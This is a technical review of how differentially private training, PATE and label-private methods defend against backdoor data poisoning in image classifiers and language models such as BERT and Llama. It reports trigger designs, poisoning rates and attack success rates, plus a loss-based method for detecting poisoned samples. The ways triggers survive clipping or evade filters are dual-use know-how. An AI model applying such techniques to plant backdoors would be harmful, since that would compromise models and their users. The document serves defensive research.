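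*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu et al., 2022) reports an experiment in which DP-SGD lowered clean accuracy but left two of three backdoors in place. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a noise level of 0.1 and patches on 1% of the training images. Clean accuracy dropped from about 95% to 71%, although part of this loss may come from a change to the network's normalization layers that DP-SGD required. The ASR stayed at 99.9% for a three-by-three checkerboard patch and 99.7% for a two-by-two checkerboard, but fell from 98.5% to 4.1% for a two-by-two random pattern. The poisoning rate, clipping and noise were the same for all three. The illustration has no term that distinguishes the patches, so the outcome must also depend on how easily the network learns each pattern.

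Noise slows learning more than clipping does. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) trained a language model to classify the sentiment of movie reviews under four clipping settings, each with and without noise. With noise, the validation loss was higher at every checkpoint from step 50 to step 400. The gap was widest at step 50 or 100 and then narrowed. A developer who stops such a run early could therefore conclude that noise blocked a backdoor when it only delayed it.

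Xu and Chen's theory shows how the causes interact. They study a small image network with two layers and bound the test loss on a group of examples that share a feature. Up to constant factors, the bound is

$$e^{-\Lambda\gamma\lVert u\rVert^2 T/m}\,\ell_0 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}\,\gamma\Lambda} + \frac{m}{\Lambda\gamma F}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the group's share of the $n$ training examples, $\lVert u\rVert$ is the strength of its feature, $\ell_0$ is the loss before training and $m$ measures the size of the network. $\Lambda$ is a clipping factor that falls as the clipping bound gets tighter, and $F$ is the strength of the feature divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The term with $T$ is the loss that remains because training was too short. It disappears with enough steps, but the last term, which comes from the noise, does not.

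Patched images can be treated as a small group whose feature is the patch, although Xu and Chen did not study backdoors. Both terms then depend on the product $\Lambda\gamma$. Tight clipping and a low poisoning rate make the model learn the trigger more slowly and make the same noise more damaging to that learning. Because the effects multiply, an experiment that removes one also changes the strength of the others.

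### Comparisons in language models

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared how much models memorize under ordinary training, clipping alone and full DP-SGD, with other conditions matched. They fine-tuned four small language models on data containing secrets (email addresses and phone numbers), each repeated between one and 50 times. They then checked whether a model would produce a secret when given the text before it. A repeated secret resembles a backdoor in that several records push the model toward the same output.

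With ordinary training, LLaMA-3.2-1B leaked at least half of the secrets that occurred 10 times. With clipping alone, secrets had to occur 50 times before the model leaked at least half of them. Clipping raised this threshold from 10 to 20 repetitions for Gemma-2-2B and left it at 50 for Gemma-3-1B. The fourth model leaked less than half under every condition. Full DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 5$ prevented every extraction, even at 50 repetitions.

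In this experiment, noise achieved what clipping did not. The illustration predicts this, because only 50 of the 83,450 records are involved. With a batch size of 64 and three passes through the data, the ratio of push to noise for one such secret is about 2.4 at a noise multiplier of 1, if we ignore the optimizer's effect. But noise slows learning, and all three conditions had the same number of training steps, so the models trained with noise may have been further from memorizing anything. Comparing the models at equal clean accuracy would help distinguish the two explanations.

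*Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing how defenses affect risks they were not designed for, reports results for an actual trigger. The model was Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned on 67,349 movie-review sentences. The trigger was the string "cf", placed at a random position in the sentence. Poisoning rates are shares of the whole training set, and each figure is an average over five runs.

| Poisoned records | ASR without defense | ASR at ε = 8 | ASR at ε = 1 |
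|---|---|---|---|
| 67 (0.1%) | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 (1%) | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 (5%) | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

*Amulet* attributes the pattern partly to group privacy, but that guarantee is too weak to limit the effect of 67 records, even at $\varepsilon = 1$. Its other explanation is that clipping and noise can suppress a few dozen poisoned records because they are outliers, whereas thousands of records with a shared gradient direction are not outliers. This explanation fits the pattern better and agrees with the illustration.

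With 67 records at $\varepsilon = 8$, clean accuracy was 94.2%, less than two points below that of a model trained normally on clean data. The model had learned to classify reviews, so slow learning of the main task cannot explain why it had not learned the trigger. It may have been slow to learn the trigger in particular, because so few examples carried it.

The amount of noise also had little effect on ASR. Moving from $\varepsilon = 8$ to $\varepsilon = 1$, which requires more noise, lowered clean accuracy by about four more points but lowered ASR by less than five points at 673 records and by less than two at 67. This suggests that clipping is the larger factor, though *Amulet* reports no run with clipping alone.

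## Choosing settings for a centrally trained model

A developer who trains with DP-SGD on pooled data must decide whether to train all or part of the model, then choose an optimizer, a learning rate, a clipping bound, and a noise multiplier that meets a target $\varepsilon$. Each choice affects ASR and clean accuracy. Razmi and colleagues varied most of these settings against one attack and compared DP-SGD with three other private training methods.

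On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, Razmi and colleagues patched half the training images of one class, the base class, and gave them the label of another, the target class. On CIFAR-10, this poisoned 2,500 images, or 5% of the training set. They measured attack success rate (ASR) only on patched test images from the base class. They left out data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly altering training images, because it weakens such attacks. A developer who uses augmentation would probably face a weaker attack.

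### Training from scratch or fine-tuning

For MNIST, Razmi and colleagues trained a small network from scratch. For CIFAR-10, they started from ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on the large photo collection ImageNet. They kept its weights fixed and trained only a new two-layer classification head on its features. Without any defense, the CIFAR-10 model reached 91.24% clean accuracy and an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.1%.

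Private training loses less accuracy when only the head is trained. DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains, and the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. The head has about 530,000 parameters and the whole network about 24 million, so training the whole network would make the noise vector nearly seven times as long at the same clipping bound and noise multiplier.

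Frozen features may also make the trigger harder to learn. When a network learns MNIST from scratch, clean images don't counteract the poisoned images' updates to the weights connected to the dark corner. A frozen network mixes the patch with the rest of the picture, so a patched dog and a clean dog probably produce similar features. Gradients from clean dogs labeled "dog" would then largely oppose those from patched dogs labeled "truck". The undefended head learned to separate them, so the features must carry some trace of the patch, but clipping and noise make a faint distinction harder to learn.

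Differentially private training of the head protects only against poison in the new training data. It leaves the pretrained network's weights unchanged, so any backdoor already in them remains.

### Optimizer, learning rate and clipping bound

Razmi and colleagues tried SGD with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01, and RMSProp, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. With the clipping bound fixed at 1.2, more noise generally lowered both clean accuracy and ASR, but the tradeoff between them depended on the optimizer. Models trained with SGD resisted the backdoor better than those trained with RMSProp but lost slightly more accuracy.

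They then fixed the noise multiplier at 5.6 and varied the clipping bound. Under SGD, the two learning rates produced different patterns of ASR, probably because a tighter bound also shortens the training steps. When most gradients are longer than the bound, lowering it from 1 to 0.1 has much the same effect as cutting the learning rate tenfold. RMSProp largely cancels this effect because it rescales the steps.

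With a learning rate of 0.01, a small clipping bound and heavy noise, the model had trouble learning the ordinary task but still learned the trigger. Razmi and colleagues suspect that such short, noisy steps are too little to learn the variety of normal images but enough to learn a striking patch that repeats exactly. This fits the evidence that models often learn triggers before the main task. Poor clean accuracy therefore does not show that the backdoor has failed. Part of the high ASR may come from ordinary misclassification, since a badly trained model can label many dogs "truck" even without a patch, and this ASR does not subtract those errors.

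A developer who tightens the clipping bound under SGD should therefore try a higher learning rate too. Razmi and colleagues give no universal setting. Neither accuracy nor ASR changed steadily with the bound, and they consider it hard to choose the best value without knowing the attack. It is also unclear which optimizer they used. Their preprint lists SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and a clipping bound of 2 as the best DP-SGD settings on both datasets, but the published version omits that list and gives RMSProp with a learning rate of 0.001.

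### Noise multiplier and target epsilon

Once the batch size and the number of steps are fixed, the noise multiplier determines $\varepsilon$. With the preprint's batches of 512 and 50 passes through CIFAR-10, training takes about 4,900 steps. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$, a standard approximation gives an $\varepsilon$ of roughly 0.5 for a noise multiplier of 5.6 and roughly 2 for one of 1.6.

The right $\varepsilon$ depends on how much poisoned data the developer expects. Against the full attack, which poisoned half the base class, DP-SGD gave its best results at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Razmi and colleagues also tested a weaker attack that poisoned 10% of the base class (500 images, or 1% of the training set). Against this attack, the largest $\varepsilon$ that kept ASR at or below 1% was 2, with clean accuracy of 88.67%, about 2.6 points below the undefended model. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would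 reduce accuracy further and could lower ASR by at most 1 point.

Another test held $\varepsilon$ at 1 and increased the poisoned share of the base class. Up to a share of 10%, DP-SGD and two label-only methods stopped the attack almost completely, with accuracy about 10% lower than without a defense. Above 10%, the attack success rate rose with the poisoned share while clean accuracy barely changed, so a developer could not detect the attack from ordinary test scores.

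The privacy guarantee cannot explain the defense's success against 500 poisoned images, because group privacy sets no useful limit for so many records. Noise is also an unlikely explanation. By the earlier calculation, 500 poisoned images would produce a steady push about 64 times the noise, even at a noise multiplier of 5.6. Competition from clean images is more plausible. There are nine clean dog images for each patched one when the attacker poisons 10% of the dogs, but only one when the attacker poisons half. If this explanation is right, the poisoning rate within the class matters as well as the rate across the whole dataset, but Razmi and colleagues did not vary the two separately.

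They also compared the training loss on patched and clean images. Without noise, the loss on patched images fell below the clean loss within the first few passes. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the loss on patched images was higher than the clean loss. They suggest stopping DP-SGD early, before the model fits the patched images. This works only if the model learns the main task first, and their runs with a low learning rate show that it may not.

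Average accuracy can also hide harm to particular images. Oprea and Jagielski measured what they call friendly fire, the chance that a defense noticeably raises the loss on an image not under attack. For a linear classifier trained on clean MNIST digits with objective perturbation at $\varepsilon = 1$, the median image had a 28% chance of its loss rising by more than 0.1. With clipping alone, the median chance of a rise of more than even 0.01 was zero at three of the four clipping bounds they tried and 3% at the loosest. A developer comparing noise levels should therefore check accuracy by class or group as well as overall.

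### PATE: a vote among teachers

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) leaves the gradients alone and adds noise to a vote. It needs a set of unlabeled public data as well as the private training data. In the version that Razmi and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. Split the private data into separate parts and train one model, called a teacher, on each part.
2. Show the teachers a public image and count their votes for each label.
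3. Add Gaussian noise to the vote count (the "selection noise") and discard the image if the leading label falls short of a threshold.
4. For an image that passes, add new noise to the counts (the "result noise") and take the label with the highest total.
5. Train a new model, the student, on the public images with these labels, and release only the student.

Each private record affects one teacher and so can change only one vote, which the noise can hide.

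For CIFAR-10, Razmi and colleagues treated 10,000 training images as public and by default divided the rest among 200 teachers, about 200 images each. Some of the public images also carried the patch. PATE doesn't use any labels on public images, so the attacker's false labels on them have no effect. The student learns the backdoor only if the teachers label patched dogs "truck".

With half the base class poisoned, a typical teacher has about ten patched images to learn from, and some teachers will learn the trigger poorly. The threshold blocks the backdoor label when enough of these teachers vote for something else. The preprint used a threshold of 180 votes for CIFAR-10, so if 21 of the 200 teachers vote for something other than "truck", the patched image never gets that label. Razmi and colleagues found that the threshold sharply lowered ASR with very little loss of accuracy.

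Other settings had a harsher trade-off between accuracy and ASR. Using more teachers lowered both because each teacher had less data. Labeling fewer public images also lowered both, because the student had fewer examples and fewer of them carried the patch. The original PATE experiments labeled as few as 1,000 images. Razmi and colleagues kept 10,000 as their default because a smaller number would have removed much of the poison before the comparison began.

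Result noise high enough to defeat the backdoor caused a large drop in accuracy. Even at a noise level of 175, $\varepsilon$ was about 4 because the teachers answered so many queries. PATE did best without noise, and that version beat every other method in the comparison on CIFAR-10 with half the base class poisoned. A threshold alone gives no differential privacy, so the defense came from splitting the data and voting. A developer who needs only a backdoor defense can use the vote without noise, but one who also needs a privacy guarantee has less reason to choose PATE.

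### Privacy for labels only

Label differential privacy protects only the labels and treats the images as public. Two datasets are adjacent if they differ in the label of one example. It needs less noise than protecting the images too, and it addresses the false labels that make this attack harmful, since a patched image of a dog is harmless if its label is still "dog".

The guarantee is no stronger against hundreds of false labels than that of ordinary differential privacy. It also does not cover an attacker who changes only images, for example by adding a patch to correctly labeled pictures of trucks so that the model learns to associate the patch with trucks. Razmi and colleagues tested only the attack with false labels.

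ALIBI, one of two methods tested, represents each label as a list of numbers, with 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. It adds random Laplace noise to the list once, before training, then uses Bayes' rule at each training step to estimate the likely label from the noisy numbers. In the experiments, more noise lowered accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) roughly in proportion, so no ALIBI setting was especially good against the full attack.

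The other method, LP-2ST, trains in two stages and uses randomized response, which sometimes replaces a label with a random one:

1. Divide the training data into two parts.
2. Randomize the labels in the first part and train a model on them.
3. Use this model to list the most likely labels for each image in the second part.
4. Randomize the second part's labels again, choosing only from each image's list, and train the final model.

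The list matters because randomized response with $K$ possible labels keeps the recorded one with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+K-1)$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, this probability is 23% for ten labels and 73% for two. If the recorded label is not on the list, the method picks another. A patched dog image labeled "truck" therefore loses its false label whenever the first model gives "truck" a low probability.

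A temperature setting controls how strongly LP-2ST favors the first model's top predictions. Lower temperatures raised accuracy and, to the surprise of Razmi and colleagues, also lowered ASR. They suspect that a patched image still looks enough like its true class for the first model to rank that class near the top, so a lower temperature favors the true class more strongly. Putting more data in the first stage improved accuracy but had no clear effect on ASR.

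At $\varepsilon = 1$, with half the base class poisoned, LP-2ST reached 78% accuracy and an ASR of 39%. With 10% poisoned, almost the same setting gave an ASR of 1% or less at similar accuracy. The table shows the highest accuracy and $\varepsilon$ that each method achieved on CIFAR-10 while keeping ASR to at most 1% against this weaker attack.

| Method | Clean accuracy | ε | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
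| DP-SGD | 88.67% | 2 | 140 seconds |
| PATE | 85.02% | No noise | 220 seconds |
| ALIBI | 89.53% | 2, labels only | 59 seconds |
| LP-2ST | 79.9% | 0.9, labels only | 58 seconds |

ALIBI was slightly more accurate than DP-SGD and took less than half the time, but its $\varepsilon$ of 2 is a weaker guarantee because it covers only labels. PATE's student learned from at most 10,000 images, which probably explains much of its lower accuracy. The differences in time would matter more when training a whole network than a small head, because DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for every example and PATE trains hundreds of models.

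### Text classifiers

Xu, Wang and colleagues ran an early test on language models in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* (2021). They put the phrase "differential privacy" at the start of a few training texts and gave those texts a false label. They attacked three classifiers: a simple model that combines word vectors, a convolutional network and the pretrained language model BERT. They poisoned 100 IMDb movie reviews, 500 DBPedia encyclopedia entries and 25 short questions from TREC, which is less than 0.5% of each training set.

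The adjusted attack success rate (ASR) is the rate at which test texts with the trigger received the target label, minus the rate at which the same texts received it without the trigger. A text that the model would have misclassified anyway therefore does not count toward the attack, and the adjusted ASR can fall slightly below zero. In six of the nine combinations of model and dataset, at least one setting brought the adjusted ASR below 5% while reducing accuracy by less than 5%.

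The table shows BERT's results with clipping, noise or both. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then adjusted ASR.

| Dataset | Clipping bound | Noise multiplier | Clipping alone | Noise alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | $10^{-4}$ | 0.005 | 87.4%, 50.1% | 87.5%, 90.8% | 86.8%, 33.9% |
| DBPedia | $10^{-3}$ | 0.005 | 99.1%, 99.4% | 99.1%, 99.2% | 99.2%, 44.5% |
| TREC | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 92.8%, 95.1% | 87.2%, 80.2% | 87.4%, 30.8% |

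Xu and colleagues conclude that using tight clipping and noise together is better, but their other runs make this less certain. On IMDb, doubling the noise multiplier to 0.01 without tight clipping cut ASR to 4.3% at 86.4% accuracy. On DBPedia, the same change cut ASR to zero at 99.1% accuracy. Both results beat the combined settings in the table. Only TREC clearly supports the combination, because noise alone did not remove the backdoor there until accuracy had fallen to 40.4%. Xu and colleagues suggest that TREC is harder to defend because its questions average 11 words, so the trigger makes up a larger part of each text.

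Small changes in a setting could decide whether the backdoor worked. For the convolutional network on DBPedia, a clipping bound of $10^{-4}$ left ASR at 98.8%, while a bound of $10^{-5}$ cut it to 0.2% with almost no change in accuracy. A developer who tried only the looser bound would have wrongly dismissed the defense.

The best bound also depended on the trigger. In a second attack by Xu and colleagues, the attacker used a trained model's gradients to find words that already misled it. On the same network and dataset, ASR was still 98.6% at a bound of $10^{-5}$. Removing the backdoor required a bound of $10^{-7}$, at which accuracy was 96.8%. A bound tuned against an arbitrary phrase may therefore fail against carefully chosen words.

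Xu and colleagues report no $\varepsilon$, and noise multipliers as small as 0.005 give no useful privacy guarantee, so their results are evidence about clipping and small amounts of noise. Training also took longer. In a comparison with a clipping bound of $10^{-6}$, the models needed 28.7 passes through the data on average, compared with 8.9 for ordinary training.

### Private fine-tuning of language models

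The closest recent test is in *Amulet*, which used Llama-3.2-3B to classify the sentiment of movie reviews, with "cf" as the trigger. The attacker therefore wanted a wrong label rather than a particular piece of text. *Amulet* trained the model with LoRA, which keeps a language model's original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices.

DP-SGD protected less in that test as the number of poisoned records rose from 67 to 3,367. *Amulet* also tested six poisoned records. The undefended ASR averaged only 17.4%, so the attack was unreliable even without a defense, and DP-SGD lowered the ASR to 2.4% at $\varepsilon = 8$. Across all these poisoning rates, private training lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 points at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 7.6 points at $\varepsilon = 1$.

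The paper also tested ONION, a defense that removes out-of-place words from both the training texts and the inputs at test time. ONION held ASR between 6.8% and 8.3% at every poisoning rate, with an accuracy loss of about two points. DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 8$ reduced accuracy by about the same amount. Its ASR was lower than ONION's with 67 poisoned records but far higher with 673 or more. The trigger "cf" is easy for ONION to catch because it is not a word. A trigger made of ordinary words would be harder to filter out, while DP-SGD does not depend on detecting the trigger.

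Small image experiments are a poor guide to safe settings for other models, as the comparison with CIFAR-10 shows. Razmi and colleagues poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, and DP-SGD kept ASR to 1% or less at $\varepsilon = 2$. *Amulet* also poisoned 1% of its training set, or 673 records, but ASR was 50.2% even at the stricter $\varepsilon = 1$. One possible reason is that LoRA can change how the model processes "cf" internally, whereas the CIFAR-10 head had to work with fixed features. The tasks, triggers and models also differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Protection fades in both experiments as poison increases, but the amount of poison at which it fades in one cannot be assumed for the other.

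The drawbacks of private fine-tuning vary just as much. *LoRA-Leak* (2025), a study of privacy attacks on fine-tuned language models, reports noticeable performance losses for Llama-2 even at $\varepsilon = 10$. Private training also took between 7 and 31 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the dataset. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), which studied federated training of question-answering models, the largest noise multiplier that kept training stable was 0.0001, which the paper describes as too little noise for a practical privacy defense.

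No published experiment appears to test DP-SGD against backdoor poisoning in a language model that writes free text. The attack works well without a defense. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B with LoRA to follow instructions, poisoned 2% of the data, and measured attack success rates of 85% to 89% for three kinds of backdoor.

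Two related attacks on generative models give mixed evidence. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 4$ reduced ASR to zero but lost more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The attacker also controlled the model's code and could have switched DP-SGD off. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) used poisoned data without a trigger to help extract secrets from GPT-2 Small, and DP-SGD stopped the attack only at noise levels that made the model unusable.

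## Finding poisoned samples with a privately trained model

A developer can also use DP-SGD to look for poisoned samples and then train the final model some other way. This is attractive because private training costs accuracy, and a developer who knows which samples are poisoned can delete them and train normally on the rest. Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy*, proposed using the loss of a privately trained model as the detector. The full procedure has four steps:

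1. Train a model on the suspect data with DP-SGD.
2. Compute the trained model's loss on every training sample.
3. Sort the samples by loss, and inspect or remove those at the top.
4. Retrain on the samples that remain.

Du and colleagues measured how well the ranking separates poisoned samples from clean ones. They did not remove the suspected samples and retrain, so their results don't show how safe the final model would be.

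### Why poisoned samples keep a high loss

For a classifier, the loss on a sample is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. For example, an attacker might add a trigger patch to an image of a seven and label it "eight". A model that has not learned the trigger treats the image as an ordinary seven and might give "eight" a probability of 0.1%, for a loss of about 6.9. A model with a working backdoor might give "eight" a probability of 99%, for a loss of about 0.01, which would not distinguish the image from a clean one.

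A definition of memorization described in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) explains why private training helps. A model has memorized a sample's label if removing that sample from the training set would significantly change the model's probability of giving that label. Differential privacy limits this change, so a private model has to classify each sample mostly by what it learned from the others. The model can learn to label a clean seven correctly from thousands of other sevens, but it can learn to call a patched seven an "eight" only from the other patched images, so the method should work best when there are few of them.

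### Measuring a ranking

The number of poisoned samples a developer catches depends on the loss threshold, so Du and colleagues report two scores that cover all thresholds. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample has a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is close to an average of precision. When samples are ranked from highest loss to lowest, the precision at each poisoned sample is the share of samples up to and including it that are poisoned, and the average is taken over all poisoned samples.

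Suppose 10 of 1,000 images are poisoned, and the ranking places ten clean images first and the poisoned ones in places 11 to 20. Each poisoned image outranks 980 of the 990 clean ones, so AUROC is about 99%. AUPR is only about 33%, because poisoned images make up 1 in 11 of the images checked when the developer reaches the first poisoned one, and 10 in 20 at the last. A random order would give an AUROC of about 50% and an AUPR of about 1%. When poison is rare, AUPR gives a better idea of how many clean images a person would have to look through.

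### The backdoor test on MNIST

Du and colleagues used an attack from *BadNets*. They inverted four pixels in the bottom right corner of randomly chosen training images and raised each label by one, with nine becoming zero. They then trained a small convolutional network for 60 passes in batches of 200, with a clipping bound of 1. Poisoning rates in the table are shares of all 60,000 training images, and the runs with noise use a noise multiplier of 0.1.

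| Poisoned images | Training | AUPR | AUROC | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (0.5%) | Ordinary | 73.01% | 99.26% | 98.93% | 47.85% |
| 300 (0.5%) | Clipping only | 91.22% | 99.92% | 97.66% | 0.23% |
| 300 (0.5%) | Clipping and noise | 92.16% | 99.93% | 97.55% | 0.25% |
| 600 (1%) | Ordinary | 27.02% | 95.23% | 98.95% | 97.12% |
| 600 (1%) | Clipping only | 92.11% | 99.88% | 97.84% | 0.35% |
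| 600 (1%) | Clipping and noise | 94.85% | 99.93% | 97.7% | 0.28% |
| 3,000 (5%) | Ordinary | 14.85% | 78.88% | 99.11% | 98.1% |
| 3,000 (5%) | Clipping only | 95.33% | 99.79% | 97.46% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 (5%) | Clipping and noise | 95.33% | 99.82% | 97.34% | 0.39% |

With ordinary training, poisoned images became harder to detect as the attack became more effective. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor worked only about half the time, and many poisoned images still had a high loss. At 1%, the network had learned the trigger, and on average about 2,800 clean images had a higher loss than a poisoned one. Gradient clipping reduced that number to about 70.

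Adding noise improved detection only slightly over clipping alone. Of the four noise multipliers between 0.005 and 0.1, the best raised AUPR by 1.4 points at 0.5% poisoning, by 3 points at 1% and not at all at 5%. The 5% results do not support Du and colleagues' conclusion that higher poisoning rates need more noise, because clipping alone tied for the best score. In further runs with a noise multiplier of 0.5, loosening the clipping bound from 1 to 3 lowered AUPR from 93.46% to 88.05% at 1% poisoning. ASR stayed below 0.5% in every run with clipping.

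These runs include the clipping-only control that *Amulet* lacks, and they are strong evidence that clipping alone can stop a backdoor. However, this attack is probably easier to stop than most. The patched images push the model toward ten different labels, so their gradients are less aligned than in an attack with one target. Even at 5% poisoning, there are about 19 clean images of each digit for every patched one. Razmi and colleagues, who used a single target label and patched up to half of one class, found DP-SGD much less effective at the higher poisoning rates.

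### Letters among digits, and server logs

Du and colleagues developed the method to find outliers in general and tested it on two tasks that involved no attacker. In one, they replaced some MNIST training images with letters from A to J and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs each image. Its loss is the reconstruction error, which should be high for letters if the network has learned only digits. The table gives AUPR for finding the letters in the training set.

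| Noise multiplier | 0.1% letters | 0.5% letters | 5% letters | 10% letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.92% | 92.12% | 84.33% | 72.16% |
| 0 (clipping only) | 99.89% | 98.3% | 83.86% | 77.8% |
| 1 | 100% | 98.28% | 94.92% | 81.87% |
| 5 | 99.87% | 98.51% | 96.78% | 95.25% |
| 10 | 90.24% | 91.88% | 96.6% | 97.07% |
| 50 | 65.94% | 70.34% | 86.58% | 88.49% |

Noise clearly helped here, and the best amount rose with the share of letters in the training data. Ordinary training began to perform worse when that share reached 0.5%. Du and colleagues attribute this to the batch size, since a batch of 200 then contains one letter on average. At a noise multiplier of 50, the network no longer trained properly, and it reconstructed digits badly too.

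Clipping likely did less in this test partly because an autoencoder can learn to copy letters without getting worse at digits, so the gradients from digits do little to oppose the clipped gradients from letters. In the backdoor runs, by contrast, a patched seven labeled "eight" conflicts with the clean sevens. Those runs also had little room for improvement once clipping had raised AUPR above 90%, and none used a noise multiplier above 0.5.

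The other task used logs from Hadoop, a system for storing and processing data on many machines. An existing detector, DeepLog, predicts the next log entry and raises an alarm if the actual entry is not among its $k$ most likely predictions. In a test set with 16,838 abnormal sessions and 553,366 normal ones, DeepLog's best published result was 619 missed anomalies and 833 false alarms. When Du and colleagues trained the detector using DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of 1 and set $k = 18$, it missed 383 anomalies and raised 762 false alarms. A noise multiplier of 0.25 with $k = 15$ reduced the missed anomalies to 123 but increased the false alarms to 1,040. They consider the extra false alarms acceptable because an administrator can check a false alarm, while a missed anomaly may go unnoticed until it causes serious damage.

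The log result is weaker evidence that a privately trained model can help find poisoned samples. DeepLog trained on only normal sessions, 4,855 of them, so the test measured how well it detects unfamiliar data. A backdoor detector has to find poisoned samples that the model has already trained on.

### What the theorem says

Du and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the gap in loss between outliers and normal data. Let $h^*$ be the model with the lowest possible average loss on clean data, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A sample $\tilde z$ is an outlier if its loss under $h^*$ exceeds the average by at least $T$. The training set has $n$ clean samples and $c$ outliers. The term $\xi$ limits how far the private algorithm's expected loss on any sample, after training on clean data, can be from the loss under $h^*$. Then, with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

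$$\mathbb{E}_h\,\ell(h,\tilde z) - \mathbb{E}_h\mathbb{E}_z\,\ell(h,z) \;\ge\; T - 2\left(\xi + \sqrt{\frac{n(e^{\varepsilon}-1+\delta)^2}{2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}} + e^{c\varepsilon} - 1 + c\,e^{c\varepsilon}\delta\right).$$

The left side is the expected loss on an outlier minus the expected loss on normal data, averaged over private training runs. The bound means that an outlier stands out from normal data at least as much as it would under the ideal model, minus a penalty. More noise raises $\xi$, because the model gets worse at everything, and lowers the other terms, because $\varepsilon$ gets smaller. An intermediate amount of noise therefore works best. Since $c$ multiplies $\varepsilon$ in the exponent, more outliers call for a smaller $\varepsilon$. The letters test shows both patterns.

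With $n = 60{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the square root in the theorem is about 570. Losses are at most 1, so the theorem then guarantees only that the gap is greater than about −1,140, which is always true. For the lower limit to be positive, the square root must be below 0.5 even if $T$ is 1, which requires an $\varepsilon$ below about 0.0015. At that value, the term $e^{c\varepsilon}-1$ is about 0.57 for 300 poisoned images, which makes the limit negative again.

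None of the experiments has an $\varepsilon$ nearly that small. The autoencoder with a noise multiplier of 10 has an $\varepsilon$ of roughly 0.14 by a standard approximation, and the square root is still about 50. Clipping without noise, which worked well against the backdoor, has no finite $\varepsilon$. The theorem explains why the best noise level rises with the number of outliers, but it does not predict the measured scores.

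### Rare samples that nobody tampered with

The detector relies on private models performing poorly on rare samples, but many rare samples are legitimate. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (2019) uses the same effect to measure how typical a sample is. It trains models at a range of $\varepsilon$ values and ranks each sample by the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which models reliably classify it correctly. Unusual handwriting and a hidden trigger can both make an image rank as atypical.

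Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, measured these false alarms for a related filter. After each pass through the data during DP-SGD, the filter removes the few samples in each class whose gradients have the largest single coordinate. They tested it on a correctly labeled version of MNIST with two classes, even and odd digits. The digits come in two colors, one for most even digits and the other for most odd digits.

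When 0.5% of each class had the unusual color, the filter removed all of those images and only about 1% of the rest. When the minority was 5% of each class, the filter removed 28% of it among even digits and 21% among odd ones. At 25%, it removed only 3% to 4% of the minority. The legitimate 0.5% group was the same size, relative to its class, as the smallest set of poisoned images in Du and colleagues' test. A developer who deletes flagged images without inspecting them may therefore remove a small group of users from the training data.

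Modi and colleagues designed the filter to protect privacy and tested it with canaries instead of working backdoors. They report the minimum $\varepsilon$ implied by the canary audit, so a lower value means that the model retained less. On MNIST, with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 10$, the filter lowered this value from 2.45 to 0.69 for one mislabeled image and from 3.46 to 0 for one image built along the direction in which the training data vary least.

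Larger groups were harder to remove. The filter caught about 75% of 500 randomly mislabeled CIFAR-10 images in one test. In another test, the measured figure for a whole group of 500 fell only from 3.54 to 2.67.

The filter still removed an image optimized to avoid it, though the optimization delayed removal from about the sixth of 100 passes to the seventeenth at the latest. An attacker who could set gradients directly evaded the filter by keeping 500 of them just below the cutoff. Malicious clients in federated learning can set gradients directly, but people who only contribute images to a pooled dataset can't.

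### Common poison and quiet triggers

Poisoned samples no longer have high loss once the model has learned the trigger. In ordinary training this often happens early, so *Anti-Backdoor Learning* looks for poison among the samples with the lowest loss. The exception in *BackdoorBench* was small corner patches, which models did not learn early. Du and colleagues tested only a patch of this kind, which may be why poisoned images still had higher loss than most clean images in their ordinary model at 5% poisoning.

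DP-SGD keeps the loss on poisoned samples high only if it stops the model from learning the trigger, which it did not do for the checkerboard patches that Gao and colleagues tested. A model that gives nearly every patched image the target label probably has a low loss on the poisoned training images too, so a search for high loss would miss them. The detector is therefore likely to fail when private training fails as a direct defense.

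Poison with correct labels can be harder to detect by its loss. A patched truck labeled "truck" already has a low loss under a good model, so it is not an outlier under Du and colleagues' definition. *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (2022) studied poison meant to expose who is in the training data, and compared mislabeled and correctly labeled samples under DP-SGD. The model's accuracy on the mislabeled poison stayed at the level of random guessing, but it learned a small portion of the correctly labeled poison, and a loss threshold would miss those samples.

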